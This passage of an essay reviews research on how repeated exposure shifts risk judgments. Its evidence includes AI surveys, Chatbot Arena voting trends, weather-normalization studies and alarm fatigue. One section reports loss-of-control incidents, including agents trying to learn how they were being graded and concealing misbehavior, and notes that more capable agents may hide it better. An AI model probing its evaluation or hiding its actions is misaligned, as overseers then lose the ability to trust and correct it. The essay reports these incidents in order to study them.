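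They defended this approach in *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had accepted their view of the economy but not their view of safety. American officials once restricted the export of encryption software because they feared it would help criminals, and later withdrew the restrictions. Automated tools have found software flaws for years on a scale no human could match, and defenders have made good use of them. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that attackers need not wait for slow-moving organizations to adopt AI, and that the transition will not be smooth by default. The encryption example is also weaker than it looks, because encryption made online banking possible, and the public may have accepted the same risk for a larger benefit without learning that the risk was small.

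Critics mostly dispute the comparison itself. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, whose members include an author of *AI 2027*, rejects six of the essay's theses, including that society can give "speculative" risks a low priority and need not prepare for dangers that are not yet immediate. This objection has force wherever the danger comes from abilities that no existing system has, because safe experience with today's systems doesn't test those abilities. Narayanan accepted a version of this limit in the 2026 conference talk *What will be left for us to work on?*, calling the framework correct and useful "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example because AI begins to improve itself.

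The largest revision followed the Hugging Face incident, in which hundreds of agents had been trying to find out how OpenAI was grading them. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) wrote that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. The first admission directly concerns their earlier claim that risks arise at deployment.

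They argue that the incidents support their "continuity hypothesis", because the misbehavior became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done. If that pattern holds, society will get warnings it can learn from. But no one can tell from the known incidents how many others stayed hidden, and more capable agents may be better at hiding their misbehavior.

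### Asking what evidence changed the estimate

Asking whether a person can name the evidence that changed their estimate helps to distinguish learning from drift. Kapoor and Narayanan can, and that evidence made them more worried. Someone who now fears flying less can point to the fall in deaths. The same test should apply to someone who has become more afraid of vaccines, since alarm can also grow without evidence.

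The evidence must be strong enough to justify the confidence placed in it. NASA's engineers could point to every shuttle that had returned with eroded seals, but those flights did not justify their confidence. Suppose a company stops reviewing an AI agent's actions after 200 tasks without a failure. By the rule of three, the failure rate could still be 1.5%, or 15 failures per 1,000 tasks. If the company had originally required a rate below 1 in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 tasks without a failure, all similar to the work ahead and checked closely enough to reveal one.

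The person may also reply that their estimate has not changed and that they now accept more risk. They then need a different reason, such as a larger benefit or a worse alternative. If they can say only that the risk no longer bothers them, drift is the more likely explanation.

The question is too strict for private individuals, who often learn soundly but forget the details. Few elevator riders know the accident rate, but they can reasonably rely on inspectors who do. A company or regulator that relaxes a safety rule should be able to answer the question, and its answer is most convincing if it wrote down in advance what evidence it would require. For example, a company that promises to stop reviewing its agent after 30,000 safe tasks has also committed to keep reviewing if the agent fails on task 12,000.

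## The case that exposure raises alarm and tightens standards

New evidence can make people more worried about a technology, as it did Kapoor and Narayanan. The third view is that repeated exposure to a hazard can itself sensitize people, making them react more strongly to it, call more things dangerous or set stricter standards. If this were the usual pattern, people would tend to tolerate less risk over time, and excessive alarm would be a bigger problem than drift.

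### How one stimulus can both dull and heighten a response

Dual-process theory is the best-known account of how repeating a stimulus can either weaken or strengthen a response. Groves and Thompson (1970), in *Habituation*, supported it with experiments on the hind-leg withdrawal reflex in cats with severed spinal cords and the startle reflex to sound in healthy rats. They proposed that repeating a stimulus causes both habituation and sensitization in the nervous system, and that these develop independently and combine to produce the observed response.

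In this theory, habituation happens on the direct route from stimulus to response, while sensitization happens in a separate "state system" that sets the animal's general level of arousal (Poon and Young, 2006, *Nonassociative learning as gated neural integrator and differentiator in stimulus-response pathways*). Animals habituate faster to weak stimuli than to strong ones, and sensitization usually results from strong or painful stimuli.

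Suppose the two effects add together, and an animal's response to the first noise in a series measures 100. By the tenth soft noise, habituation has lowered the response by 40 and arousal has raised it by 10, so it measures 70. If the noises are loud, habituation might lower the response by only 20 and arousal might raise it by 50, so the response to the tenth measures 130.

Habituation also builds up faster when the stimuli come closer together, and the response recovers after a pause. In the cats, the extra reaction that followed a strong stimulus to nearby skin faded whether or not the original stimulus continued. If people respond to technology in the same way, frequent minor problems would leave them calmer, while a severe one would alarm them temporarily. Alarm would then rise and subside after each severe problem, and standards would not tighten steadily.

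The analogy is loose because public opinion takes months or years to move and depends on news and argument, which play no part in the reflexes of a severed spinal cord. Even for reflexes, the theory has rivals, and researchers have not agreed on which is right. Uribe-Bahamonde, Becerra and colleagues (2019), in *A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation*, count three leading theories and favor one in which a response weakens over the long term because the surroundings lead the animal to expect the stimulus. The response should therefore return in a new setting. If people behave similarly, someone who has grown calm about a chatbot's mistakes at home might react to them again in a hospital.

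### When threats become rare, people find more of them

Experiments with people give the third view more direct support. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed 48 Harvard students 800 computer-generated faces, one at a time, and asked whether each person was a threat. For some students, half the faces came from the more threatening end of the range throughout, while for the others that share fell from 50% to 6% after the first 200 faces. As threatening faces became rare, the second group began to call milder faces threats, including faces they would have judged harmless at the start.

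In another experiment, 84 students played the part of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 research proposals. When the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, students became more likely to reject the ambiguous ones. In one ambiguous proposal, researchers would give people a plant that causes itching and tell them it was a natural remedy for itching.

The effect is hard to suppress. In versions where students judged whether colored dots were blue, it appeared even when experimenters told them that blue dots would become less common. It also persisted despite an instruction to stay consistent and a $10 bonus for the five most consistent students.

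These students' standards tightened after they had seen fewer serious cases, not more. Levari and colleagues also ran the dot experiment in reverse, raising the share of blue dots from 6% to 50%, and people became less willing to call a dot blue. The researchers did not try this with faces or proposals. If judgments of danger follow the same rule, people will call fewer things dangerous as dangerous things become more common, as the first view predicts. The experiments are therefore evidence that the baseline moves, but they give reason to expect tighter standards only where conditions are improving. Under this rule, a team that reviews AI incidents would become stricter when serious incidents declined and more lenient when they increased.

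Feedback can reverse this effect. In an earlier study of simulated baggage screening, people missed far more guns and knives when the share of bags containing one fell from 50% to 2%. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, set out to explain why rarity made those screeners less likely to report a target but made Levari's students more likely to. They analyzed the answers of 51 people who judged dots twice, once with feedback after every answer and once without. Both times, the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10%. Without feedback, people called more of the ambiguous dots blue after the drop, as in the original experiments, but with feedback they called fewer of them blue.

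Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice they are saying "no" more often and compensate by saying "yes", while people with feedback notice that more of their mistakes are now false alarms and hold back. A regulator who blocks a harmless product rarely finds out that it was harmless, and so may keep getting stricter. An engineer who investigates every alarm and keeps finding nothing does get that feedback, and so may become less strict.

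Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, cite more recent evidence of other limits on the effect. In some experiments, it appeared when people judged women's body size but not men's. In later work by Levari, it shrank or vanished when the rare category came to include more extreme examples. If serious AI incidents became both rarer and worse, people might not start to worry about minor ones.

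### American opinion since 2021

Surveys can show whether Americans have become more or less worried as AI has spread. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) reports six years of answers about how the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel.

| Year | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
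|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Concern about AI jumped by 14 points between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and has barely moved since. It should have fallen after 2023 if people were growing used to AI, or kept rising if each further year of exposure alarmed them more. The figures look more like a one-time shift, perhaps because many people first formed a real opinion of AI in 2023.

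The wording complicates this because the question is about *increased* use, so people in 2026 may have been judging a further increase from that year's level. Someone who disliked each new increase equally, but came to accept it within a year, would give the same answer every time. A flat line could therefore hide a good deal of adaptation.

Attitudes to AI in surveys by Bentley University and Gallup improved for two years and then worsened in 2026, especially among young adults, according to Gallup (2026). Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that nearly four in ten adults now say AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. Over roughly the same period, Pew's measure of concern hardly changed. Both results can be accurate, because judging whether AI does more harm than good is a different task from reporting how concerned one feels.

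Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likewise reports that views of AI worsened while use increased. A slight majority of Americans said AI was developing faster than they had expected. For these people, at least, AI changed faster than their expectations adjusted, so the change stayed noticeable. Respondents overall did not feel better informed, with 45% saying they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI, compared with 47% eleven months earlier (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026).

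These surveys compare samples taken at different times, so they don't show how any individual changed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) followed the same 89 people, but only for one evening. In March 2026 Nate Soares, who has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, gave a short talk at Harvard and then answered counterarguments from Greg Kestin and questions from the audience. Before and after the event, the 89 people estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power if its developers went largely unimpeded. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

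People who had previously heard little about the subject changed their estimates the most. Of these 15, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it. This fits the idea that an argument has the largest effect when people first seriously encounter it, either because newcomers have more to learn or because the others have heard it before.

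Another result counts against steady sensitization. Before the talk, people who had heard a great deal about the risk did not give significantly higher estimates than people who had heard little. The study had no comparison group, its audience had chosen to attend, and one of the two people who ran it was the speaker. The median answer to a similar question in a 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5%, but Kestin and Soares added the assumption about unimpeded development, so the two results do not form a trend.

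### Harsher verdicts on unchanged models

In all these polls, AI was changing while people judged it. The Chatbot Arena study avoids this problem because voters judged unchanged models without knowing their names. The rate at which they rejected both answers still rose by 1.71 percentage points a month.

Chen and colleagues then tested whether something other than the judges' standards could explain the rise. They first looked at fourteen pairs that visitors had judged often in both 2023 and 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose for every pair, and the overall share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

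Among the 24,508 voters whom Chen and colleagues could follow for at least a month, individual voters became harsher by 1.90 points a month, which suggests that the trend is not just a result of enthusiasts voting first and skeptics later. When a voter saw the same pair again more than a month later, the rise was 2.30 points a month, although that figure comes from only 11,642 votes. The records identify voters by network address, so some of these "voters" may be several people sharing a connection.

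Visitors might also have begun to ask harder questions. The records do not include the questions, but do include labels for their language, subject and difficulty. After Chen and colleagues adjusted for these and for the length of the conversation, the rise was still 1.57 points a month. For easy questions in English, it was 1.30 points. Rankings were less stable in 2023, when there were few votes, than in 2024. The stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner fell by up to 9.4 points before settling in December.

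If people judge every model more harshly each month, a platform that tracks one unchanged model will wrongly conclude that it is getting worse. Chen and colleagues found a way to correct for this:

1. Choose one unchanged model and set aside every pair that includes it.
2. Use the remaining unchanged pairs to estimate how much harsher votes were in each month.
3. Subtract that amount from the "both are bad" votes on the chosen model's own pairs, and see what trend is left.

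For example, if rejections rose by 10 points between January and June on all the other pairs and by 11 points on the chosen model's pairs, only one point is specific to that model. Chen and colleagues made this correction for 18 models. Before it, "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.40 points a month on these models' pairs, and 17 of the 18 seemed to be getting significantly worse. Afterwards, the average rise was 0.19 points, and only three still did. About 86% of the apparent decline was therefore common to all the models.

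The unchanged models are a fixed reference point for measuring how far the judges have moved. But the correction removes anything the votes have in common, so it would also remove the effect of harder questions or a redesigned website. It also doesn't establish which standard is right. If people now need more from AI, as Chen and colleagues note, their current dissatisfaction is worth knowing, so a platform should report both the raw and the corrected figures.

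Safety reviewers could use this method by mixing old cases into their current work without marking them as old. If reviewers in 2027 approve a case they rejected in 2025, and cannot point to anything learned since, their tolerance has probably drifted.

### Why both sides can use the Arena result

People who think familiarity sharpens judgment can point out that voters became harder to please as they gained experience. In any given month, votes from people who had already voted at least ten times were 2.56 percentage points more likely than other votes to reject both answers.

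People who worry about drift can point to the results for the whole website. Its models improved so much that a model from August 2024 would score about 78% against one from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. Yet visitors rejected both answers about as often, in 19.4% of all comparisons in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. Answers that would have impressed them in 2023 seem to have become barely acceptable.

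Both readings describe one baseline that rises as AI improves, but they differ on what this implies for danger. A more capable model can give better answers and also do more harm. As people get used to its abilities, they may demand better answers from it and feel less uneasy about the harm it could do.

Researchers could test this by showing people the same recorded demonstration of an AI system every year and asking how impressive and how worrying they find it. If both ratings fell, people would have become harder to impress and to alarm. The Arena data cover only how hard people are to impress, come from a self-selected group of voters, and stop in August 2024.

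### Whether worried people tolerate less risk

The public may become more alarmed without tolerating less risk, and Pew's series measures only the alarm. A question about the speed of AI development comes closer to measuring how much risk people accept. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 63% of adults called the pace too fast, 19% about right and 2% too slow. But the question did not cover what people would give up for a slower pace, and many might answer differently if slowing down meant waiting longer for a new medicine.

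Meanwhile, people are using AI more. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that the share of adults who use it daily in their personal lives rose from 14% in April 2025 to 21% that November, while the share who never use it personally fell from 51% to 38%. Daily use at work rose from 15% to 23%. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) also reports a substantial increase in chatbot use since 2024. The size of that increase is uncertain because Pew changed both the question and who answered it in 2026.

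Some of the heaviest users of AI are also the most pessimistic about it. In Pew Research Center's *Young adults are more skeptical about AI's future impact* (2026), 48% of adults under 30 expected AI to affect society negatively over the next 20 years, compared with 35% of those aged 65 and over. In the same survey, 66% of adults under 30 used chatbots, according to AInauten's *Americans Have Turned Against AI in Incredible Numbers* (2026). Because these figures for young adults add up to 114%, at least 14% of them must both use chatbots and expect AI to affect society negatively, and the overlap could be as high as 48%.

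These people's use of AI doesn't show that they accept the risk. One person who gives up a chatbot makes society almost no safer, and may fall behind classmates or colleagues who keep using theirs. They could use AI every day and vote for strict limits on it without contradiction, much as someone can drive to work and support a tax on gasoline. Use is better evidence of whether people accept risks that fall on the user, such as acting on a wrong answer.

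Votes are also hard to interpret, because a candidate supports many policies and a voter who worries about AI may worry more about rent. Laws at least define what a society permits, but lobbying and legislative procedure also shape them, so they can lag far behind public opinion, whether the public has come to want stricter rules or looser ones.

Data on worry and tolerance from the same people over time are scarce. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), Hümmer, Durner and colleagues surveyed students and staff at a German university three times in six months. The share who used AI daily rose from 52% to 96%. In the last round, participants were more confident that the AI's answers to hard problems were correct than in their own ability to prove them correct, and fewer than half solved the hardest problem. This could be a small example of people relying on something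 they know they cannot check. But only 21 to 36 people took part in each round, some joined or left between rounds, and the study concerned mathematics problems, where a mistake had little consequence for them.

A better study would ask the same few thousand people every year how likely they think a serious AI accident is and which legal limits they would vote for. If they began to support looser limits while still thinking an accident just as likely, that would suggest that their standards had drifted, no matter how worried they said they were, unless they could name a new benefit.

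## How quickly unusual weather comes to seem normal

Researchers have decades of records of the weather people in each place have experienced, and billions of dated remarks to compare with them. They lack comparable data for AI. *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) uses both the records and the remarks to estimate how fast people's idea of normal weather changes.

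They collected 2.18 billion Twitter posts sent by 12.8 million people in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. They counted a post as about weather if it contained a word from a fixed list, and checked 6,000 posts by hand. For each county and week, they calculated the temperature anomaly, which is the difference from the county's average for the same week of the year in 1981–1990. A week 3 °C colder than that average has an anomaly of −3 °C.

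Moore and colleagues use "remarkability" to mean how much an anomaly changes the number of weather posts. Raw counts would mislead because some counties have more Twitter users and some weeks have more rain, so the researchers adjusted for the number of users, rain, cloud, humidity, season, year and lasting differences between counties. People posted more about weather that was unusual for the place and season than about the same weather where it was typical.

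To learn whether this reaction wears off, the researchers added each county's temperature anomalies for the previous 15 years to the analysis. A run of cold Januaries greatly affected how much people said about the next one, which would not happen if they judged weather by a fixed standard. In the coldest quarter of the data, an unusually cold week drew extra comment, but similar cold two to eight years earlier reduced it. After more than five such years in a row, the extra comment had disappeared. Hot, humid weeks became unremarkable even faster, although that estimate is less precise.

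From the cold weeks, Moore and colleagues derived a formula for the temperature that people treat as normal in year y:

normal(y) = w2·T(y−2) + w3·T(y−3) + … + w8·T(y−8)

Here T(y−2) is the temperature in the same week two years earlier, and each weight w is that year's share of the total reduction in comment on the weather. Weather from two to four years ago counts most. If all seven years counted equally, the baseline would lag steady warming by five years, the same lag that the updated reference in the gas-network example eventually reaches. Because recent years count more, people's baselines probably lag by slightly less than that.

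If temperatures rise by 0.05 °C a year, people who judge what is normal by recent years will find a typical year no more than about 0.25 °C warmer than normal, even after 80 years and 4 °C of warming. Moore and colleagues calculated this effect using 40 climate simulations of the 21st century under a high-emissions scenario. The warming became very large relative to 1981–2010 but stayed only slightly above zero relative to the moving baseline, and on average 26% of years were cooler than expected. The projection assumes that people will keep updating their baseline in the same way at temperatures higher than any in the data.

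### Less comment, but no better mood

People might stop mentioning extreme temperatures because they have adapted, for example by buying warmer clothes or an air conditioner, so that the weather no longer bothers them. Or they might only have stopped being surprised. To tell these apart, Moore and colleagues measured mood by using two standard methods to score the positive and negative language in posts that did not mention the weather. Including weather posts would have made a drop in complaints about the cold look like an improvement in mood.

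Mood fell in unusually cold weeks in the cold part of the data and in unusually hot weeks in the hot, humid part. It still fell after five to ten years of continuous exposure, long after people had stopped commenting on the temperatures. If people had adapted, their mood should have recovered, so Moore and colleagues concluded that people had come to see extreme temperatures as normal but were still harmed by them. In UC Davis' *Tweets Tell Scientists How Quickly We Normalize Unusual Weather*, Moore says "extreme temperatures still make people miserable, but they stop talking about it".

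Moore and colleagues' results are good evidence that surprise can fade while discomfort remains. They do not show that people had come to accept the temperatures, because nobody asked what people would pay or vote for to avoid them. The posts cover less than three years, so the study inferred the effect of a decade's exposure by comparing places and seasons with different histories, not by following the same people. The finding about hot weeks is also fragile. When the researchers included dry heat, the effect on how much people commented shrank and became much less certain, perhaps because the wider sample included states where air conditioning is common.

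Later evidence on mood is mixed. Wang, Guetta-Jeanrenaud and colleagues (2025), in *Unequal impacts of rising temperatures on global human sentiment*, analyzed 1.2 billion social media posts from 157 countries. Above 35 °C, posts became about 25% more negative in lower-income countries and 8% more negative in richer ones, according to Dizikes (2025), in *Study links rising temperatures and declining moods*. People in richer countries may react less because they can afford to adapt. But all the posts date from 2019, so they can't show whether anyone's reaction changed over time. Moderate warming also improved mood in cooler regions, so people may stop mentioning a mild winter simply because they like it.

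In *Come Rain or Shine*, Sansone (2026) used a large British survey that interviews the same people repeatedly throughout the year. In the month after an extreme local temperature, people generally reported no significant change in happiness, sleep or other measures of well-being. This could conflict with the Twitter result, or the bad mood may have passed with the weather, before most of the interviews took place.

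### What a drop in posts can mean

Twitter users are not a representative sample of Americans. Dizikes notes that young children and the elderly, who are probably especially vulnerable to heat, use social media less than others. News organizations account for less than 5% of the weather posts that Moore and colleagues sampled, but news coverage may influence what everyone else finds worth mentioning.

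People also talk about what is new, whether or not it matters most to them. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in 137,154 posts from an online forum about the chatbot. Posts about applications such as programming became less common, even though use of ChatGPT kept growing. Among requests for help, the share about how to use it fell from 61% in January 2023 to 26% in November 2025, while the share about it not working as expected rose from 17% to 32%. People had apparently stopped discussing some uses because those uses had become routine.

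Someone may say nothing about a fifth hot March because they are bored of repeating themselves, even though they know Marches used to be cooler. But Moore and colleagues found that in counties that had recently warmed, people commented less on warm weather and *more* on cold weather. This suggests that boredom is not the whole explanation, since people would also comment more on cold weather if their baseline had moved. The result is not conclusive, because a person who posts about the first real frost in years still remembers the old normal.

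Commenting on the weather is also different from being concerned about the climate. *Record-breaking heat days disproportionately influence heat perceptions* reports on a survey of 1,605 people about the weather of 2022. Those who had experienced more record-hot days were more likely to say that daytime heat had been worse than in earlier years, but they were not significantly more likely to believe in climate change. Many people who no longer remark on the weather may still worry about the climate. In George Mason University's *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2025), 64% of Americans were at least somewhat worried about global warming, and 47% said they had personally experienced its effects.

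### Whether unusual weather changes belief and worry

Moore and colleagues found that belief in climate change was related to how warm a county had been compared with its moving baseline, even after they adjusted for the county's warming since the 1980s. They called this an initial result. If it holds, slow warming will do little to persuade people that the climate is changing, because recent weather will rarely seem unusual.

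Research in Australia fits this prediction, though not perfectly. *Disaster can sway votes but won’t deliver climate action, study shows* (Darnell, 2026) describes a comparison of weather, votes, beliefs and solar panels across postcodes from 2013 to 2022. Support for parties with stronger climate policies rose slightly when a disaster struck within a month of an election, but the effect disappeared after about four months. Belief in human-caused climate change was slightly stronger four to twelve months after a disaster, but not in the first three. Temperature or rainfall that was unusual relative to the previous 30 years had only small and inconsistent effects. One of the researchers, Ben Newell, suggests that people reset their idea of normal to recent years, but the study did not measure what anyone considered normal. An earlier conference version, *Ten Years of Extreme Weather Events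 and Their Influence on Climate Beliefs* (Ghasemi, Malavasi and colleagues, 2025), reported that long-term temperature deviations were associated with stronger belief, so the later result may depend on the method of analysis.

Sansone also found that British respondents scored about 3% higher on an index of climate beliefs in the month after extreme heat, but the increase faded within two to three months. Over about six years, repeated heat seemed to have the opposite effect. People who experienced the most hot spells gained about two points less on a 100-point scale than similar people who experienced none. A moving baseline alone would stop people learning from repeated heat, but it would not make them less concerned. Sansone suspects motivated reasoning, with the people who have the most to lose playing down the danger. The slowdown did look stronger among homeowners and people who were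 already worried, but the evidence for these differences is weak. The main result also depends on statistical adjustment, since in the raw figures every group gained between 5.1 and 5.5 points, however much heat it had experienced.

Other researchers have found lasting effects. Gazmararian and Milner (2026), in *Experience and self-interest*, followed 9,500 Americans through surveys in 2010, 2012 and 2014. Extreme heat raised support for climate policy by 2 percentage points and wildfires by 4, for up to two years, but only in counties that stand to suffer most from climate change. Gazmararian and Milner argue that people there have more to gain from preventing it. The two studies therefore differ on whether having more at stake makes people more receptive to a warning or more inclined to explain it away.

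A flood may affect people's beliefs for even longer. Science Times (2019) reports that people in areas with more flood damage held stronger climate beliefs three or four years later. Damage to their own homes made almost no lasting difference, so seeing damage to their community seems to have mattered more than their own losses.

Surveys taken at a single time often find larger differences. UvA's *Extreme weather shapes climate change perceptions worldwide* (2025) describes data from more than 128,000 people in 142 countries. Those who had experienced a climate-related hazard in the past five years were more likely than others in their country to call climate change a very serious threat. *Floods and public perceptions of climate change* (Alkon, 2026) reports a 17.4 percentage point gap in concern for floods. People who already worry about the climate may be more likely to remember a hazard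 and report it, which could explain part of these gaps.

Surveying people before and after an event avoids much of this problem. According to the science news service idw, researchers who did this for Hurricane Helene found no change in concern or in support for climate policy, even among people exposed to the storm. They caution that the result describes group averages for one hurricane.

How people explain extreme weather may matter as much as whether they experience it. *Extreme weather event attribution predicts climate policy support across the world* (Cologna, Meiler et al., 2025) reports a survey of 71,922 people in 68 countries. People who blamed climate change for extreme weather were more likely to support climate policies. For five of seven kinds of event, the share of a country's population exposed to it did not predict support. But the researchers did not know which respondents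 had been exposed, and people who favor climate policy may be quicker to blame climate change.

News coverage supplies some of these explanations. *Climate news mediates extreme weather effects on climate change concern* (Peisker, Hoffmann and Muttarak, 2026) studied 200 European regions from 2014 to 2019. Unusually warm weeks raised the share of people who named climate change as one of the European Union's two most important issues, and national news coverage accounted for roughly 12% to 15% of the effect. The study measured warmth against a fixed period, 1981–2010, but people may have judged it against a baseline that moved slowly from year to year. Such a baseline would have given much the same result, because the study compared weeks within the same region and year.

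Together, these studies make it likely that people get used to gradual warming faster than they forget a disaster. Elbourne finds that extreme events affect Americans' climate beliefs more strongly than long-term temperature change does. The effects of disasters vary, however, and the best evidence for a lasting effect comes from places where people are most at risk.

### From weather to technology

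The speed of updating is the most useful number for technology, but the weather data can't be used to tell whether it depends on elapsed time or on the number of repetitions. A county has only one third week of January a year, so five years of unusual Januaries are also five repetitions. If updating takes five years, people should easily notice an AI hazard that doubles annually, because it would settle at about six times what they consider normal. If it takes five repetitions, someone who uses a chatbot every day could adjust within a week.

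The finding that people can stop commenting while still uncomfortable probably applies more directly to technology. Users who stop complaining about a product may have solved the problem or given up mentioning it. Online posts are better for detecting new effects than for tracking persistent ones. Dai and colleagues found that posts about emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and about using it for mental health support, began to rise soon after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Their monitoring method could have detected the rise in emotional engagement by that October, months before OpenAI publicly acknowledged it. A later decline in such posts would not by itself show that the attachments had weakened.

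Cold weeks were unpleasant whether or not people found them surprising, so Moore and colleagues could compare how much people talked about the weather with their mood. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious AI accident, by contrast, causes no discomfort in the years when nothing happens. If people stop thinking about the risk, their mood will not show that it is still there, so they depend on news, experts and incident reports to remind them. To repeat the weather study for such a risk, researchers would need a measure that does not fall when attention does, such as how often a system fails the same safety test each year.

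## Whether repeated exposure and repeated warnings dull the response

The unease that keeps people aware of a hidden danger could weaken with repetition, and so could their response to warnings about it.

### Walking a virtual plank

In *Escalating risk-taking is linked to emotional habituation*, Haj-Ali, Glickman and Sharot (2025) sent people to a frightening height in virtual reality 15 times to study unease. Each participant stood in a virtual elevator at street level and rated their anxiety and excitement from 0 to 10. The elevator then rose several hundred feet and opened onto a narrow plank in midair, where participants had 20 seconds to do whatever they liked before returning to the ground. A real plank, 5.5 meters long and 17.5 centimeters wide, lay on the laboratory floor where they saw the virtual one. The researchers measured risk-taking by the farthest point a person reached,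 and gave anyone who stepped off the plank the maximum score.

The researchers could use data from 159 of the 160 people in the main experiment. Only eight of them reached the end on the first trip. The rest tended to go farther on later trips, even though every trip began again at the elevator door. In the researchers' model, the standardized coefficient linking distance to trip number was 0.25 (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.30). Anxiety and excitement faded at about the same rate, each with a coefficient of −0.06.

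In a smaller experiment, a new group of 35 people said that points farther along the plank felt riskier, so distance was a reasonable measure of risk. In another, 30 people walked the same virtual plank at ground level, and 29 reached the end on their first attempt, so the people high up were not just learning how to walk on a plank.

People whose anxiety faded faster also increased their risk-taking faster, but the correlation was weak, at about 0.25. The speed at which anxiety faded therefore accounts for only about 6% of the variation in how quickly risk-taking increased. For excitement, the figure is about 3%. Initial anxiety did not predict how quickly people increased their risk-taking.

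These links are correlational, as Haj-Ali and colleagues acknowledge. Fading fear may have made people bolder, or something else, such as learning that the plank was safe, may have caused both changes. Everyone knew the height was an illusion, and nearly half of the participants stepped off at least once and found the fall harmless. Excluding those trips did not change the results, but even people who never fell could see that each trip ended safely. Growing bolder on a virtual plank is not a mistake, so the experiment can't show that people came to accept more danger than they should.

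### Feelings that fade and feelings that last

Hedonic adaptation is the tendency of happiness to return toward its earlier level after a good or bad change. The classic study is *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims* (1978), by Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman. On a scale from 0 to 5, 22 lottery winners rated their present happiness at 4.00 on average, 22 people from the same area at 3.82, and 29 people paralyzed in accidents at 2.96. The winners were about as happy as their neighbors, but the accident victims were clearly less happy, although popular accounts often say that both groups had returned to normal. Brickman and colleagues questioned each person only once, so they could not observe anyone adapting.

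Later studies followed the same people for years and found that adaptation is often incomplete. In *Unemployment Alters the Set Point for Life Satisfaction* (2004), Richard Lucas and colleagues used 15 years of data on more than 24,000 Germans. People became less satisfied when they lost their jobs, and on average did not fully recover even after finding new ones. In 2007 Lucas found that satisfaction also dropped among people in Germany and Britain who became disabled, and recovered little over time.

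Shane Frederick and George Loewenstein's 1999 review *Hedonic Adaptation* distinguishes two processes. A person's neutral point can shift, as in adaptation-level theory, or the person can become desensitized and react less to everything. A gas-network manager whose neutral point has moved to 134 leaks may be calm at 140 but alarmed by a sudden jump to 200, while a desensitized manager might stay calm even at 200. Frederick and Loewenstein also found that people adapt poorly to some conditions, such as noise, so repeated exposure does not always dull the response.

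Fear may fade for good or bad reasons. *Digital Security Under Compound Threats* (2026), a study of North Korean defectors in China, distinguishes "adaptive" from "erosive" habituation. Some defectors worried less about surveillance after learning more about how it worked, and protected themselves more precisely. Others relaxed only because nothing visible had happened for a long time. This was dangerous because a digital trace may do no harm until someone inspects the device months later.

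### Why people stop heeding warnings

People may fail to act on a warning because they have seen it so often that they barely notice it, because earlier false alarms have led them to disbelieve it, or because they take warnings seriously but receive more than they can handle. These problems need different remedies. For example, making a warning brighter won't persuade someone who thinks it is wrong.

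The clearest evidence of habituation comes from computer security. In *From Warning to Wallpaper* (2016), Bonnie Anderson and colleagues repeatedly showed security warnings to 25 people while scanning their brains. Activity in regions related to attention declined with repetition, but less so when the warnings' appearance kept changing. They then tracked the mouse movements of 80 people in a more realistic setting and again found less habituation to the changing warnings.

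In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Anthony Vance and colleagues found that attention to warnings fell with repeated exposure over a five-day working week but partly recovered overnight, much as simple reflexes do after a pause. In a separate three-week field experiment, people installing phone apps became substantially less likely to heed warnings about what the apps could access.

Even so, most people obey many of the warnings they see. Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt analyzed more than 25 million browser warnings in *Alice in Warningland* (2013). Users ignored about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious sites and about a quarter of Chrome's. They ignored a third of Firefox's warnings about insecure connections and 70% of Chrome's. One likely reason for this last gap is that Firefox by default remembered a site the user had approved, while Chrome repeated the warning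 on later visits.

*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Barbara Drew and colleagues, 2014) reports more than 2.5 million alarms in 31 days from 77 intensive-care beds. Audible alarms averaged 187 per bed per day. The researchers checked 12,671 alarms that warned of abnormal heart rhythms and judged 89% of them false.

Christopher Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses in a children's hospital for 210 hours. In intensive care, 87% of the alarms about patients' conditions needed no action, compared with 99% on the ordinary ward. Nurses responded more slowly when they had received more unneeded alarms in the previous two hours. They may have stopped noticing the sound, decided it was probably false, or been busy with another patient. Response times alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

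Jessica Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied electronic reminders to doctors and found that the odds of a doctor accepting a reminder fell by about 30% with each additional reminder during the same patient visit. Acceptance also fell when more of the reminders were repeats. But doctors did not become less responsive to a newly introduced alert over time, although simple habituation would predict that they would. The number of uninformative reminders seems to have mattered more than how long doctors had been seeing them.

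### Whether false alarms cost lives

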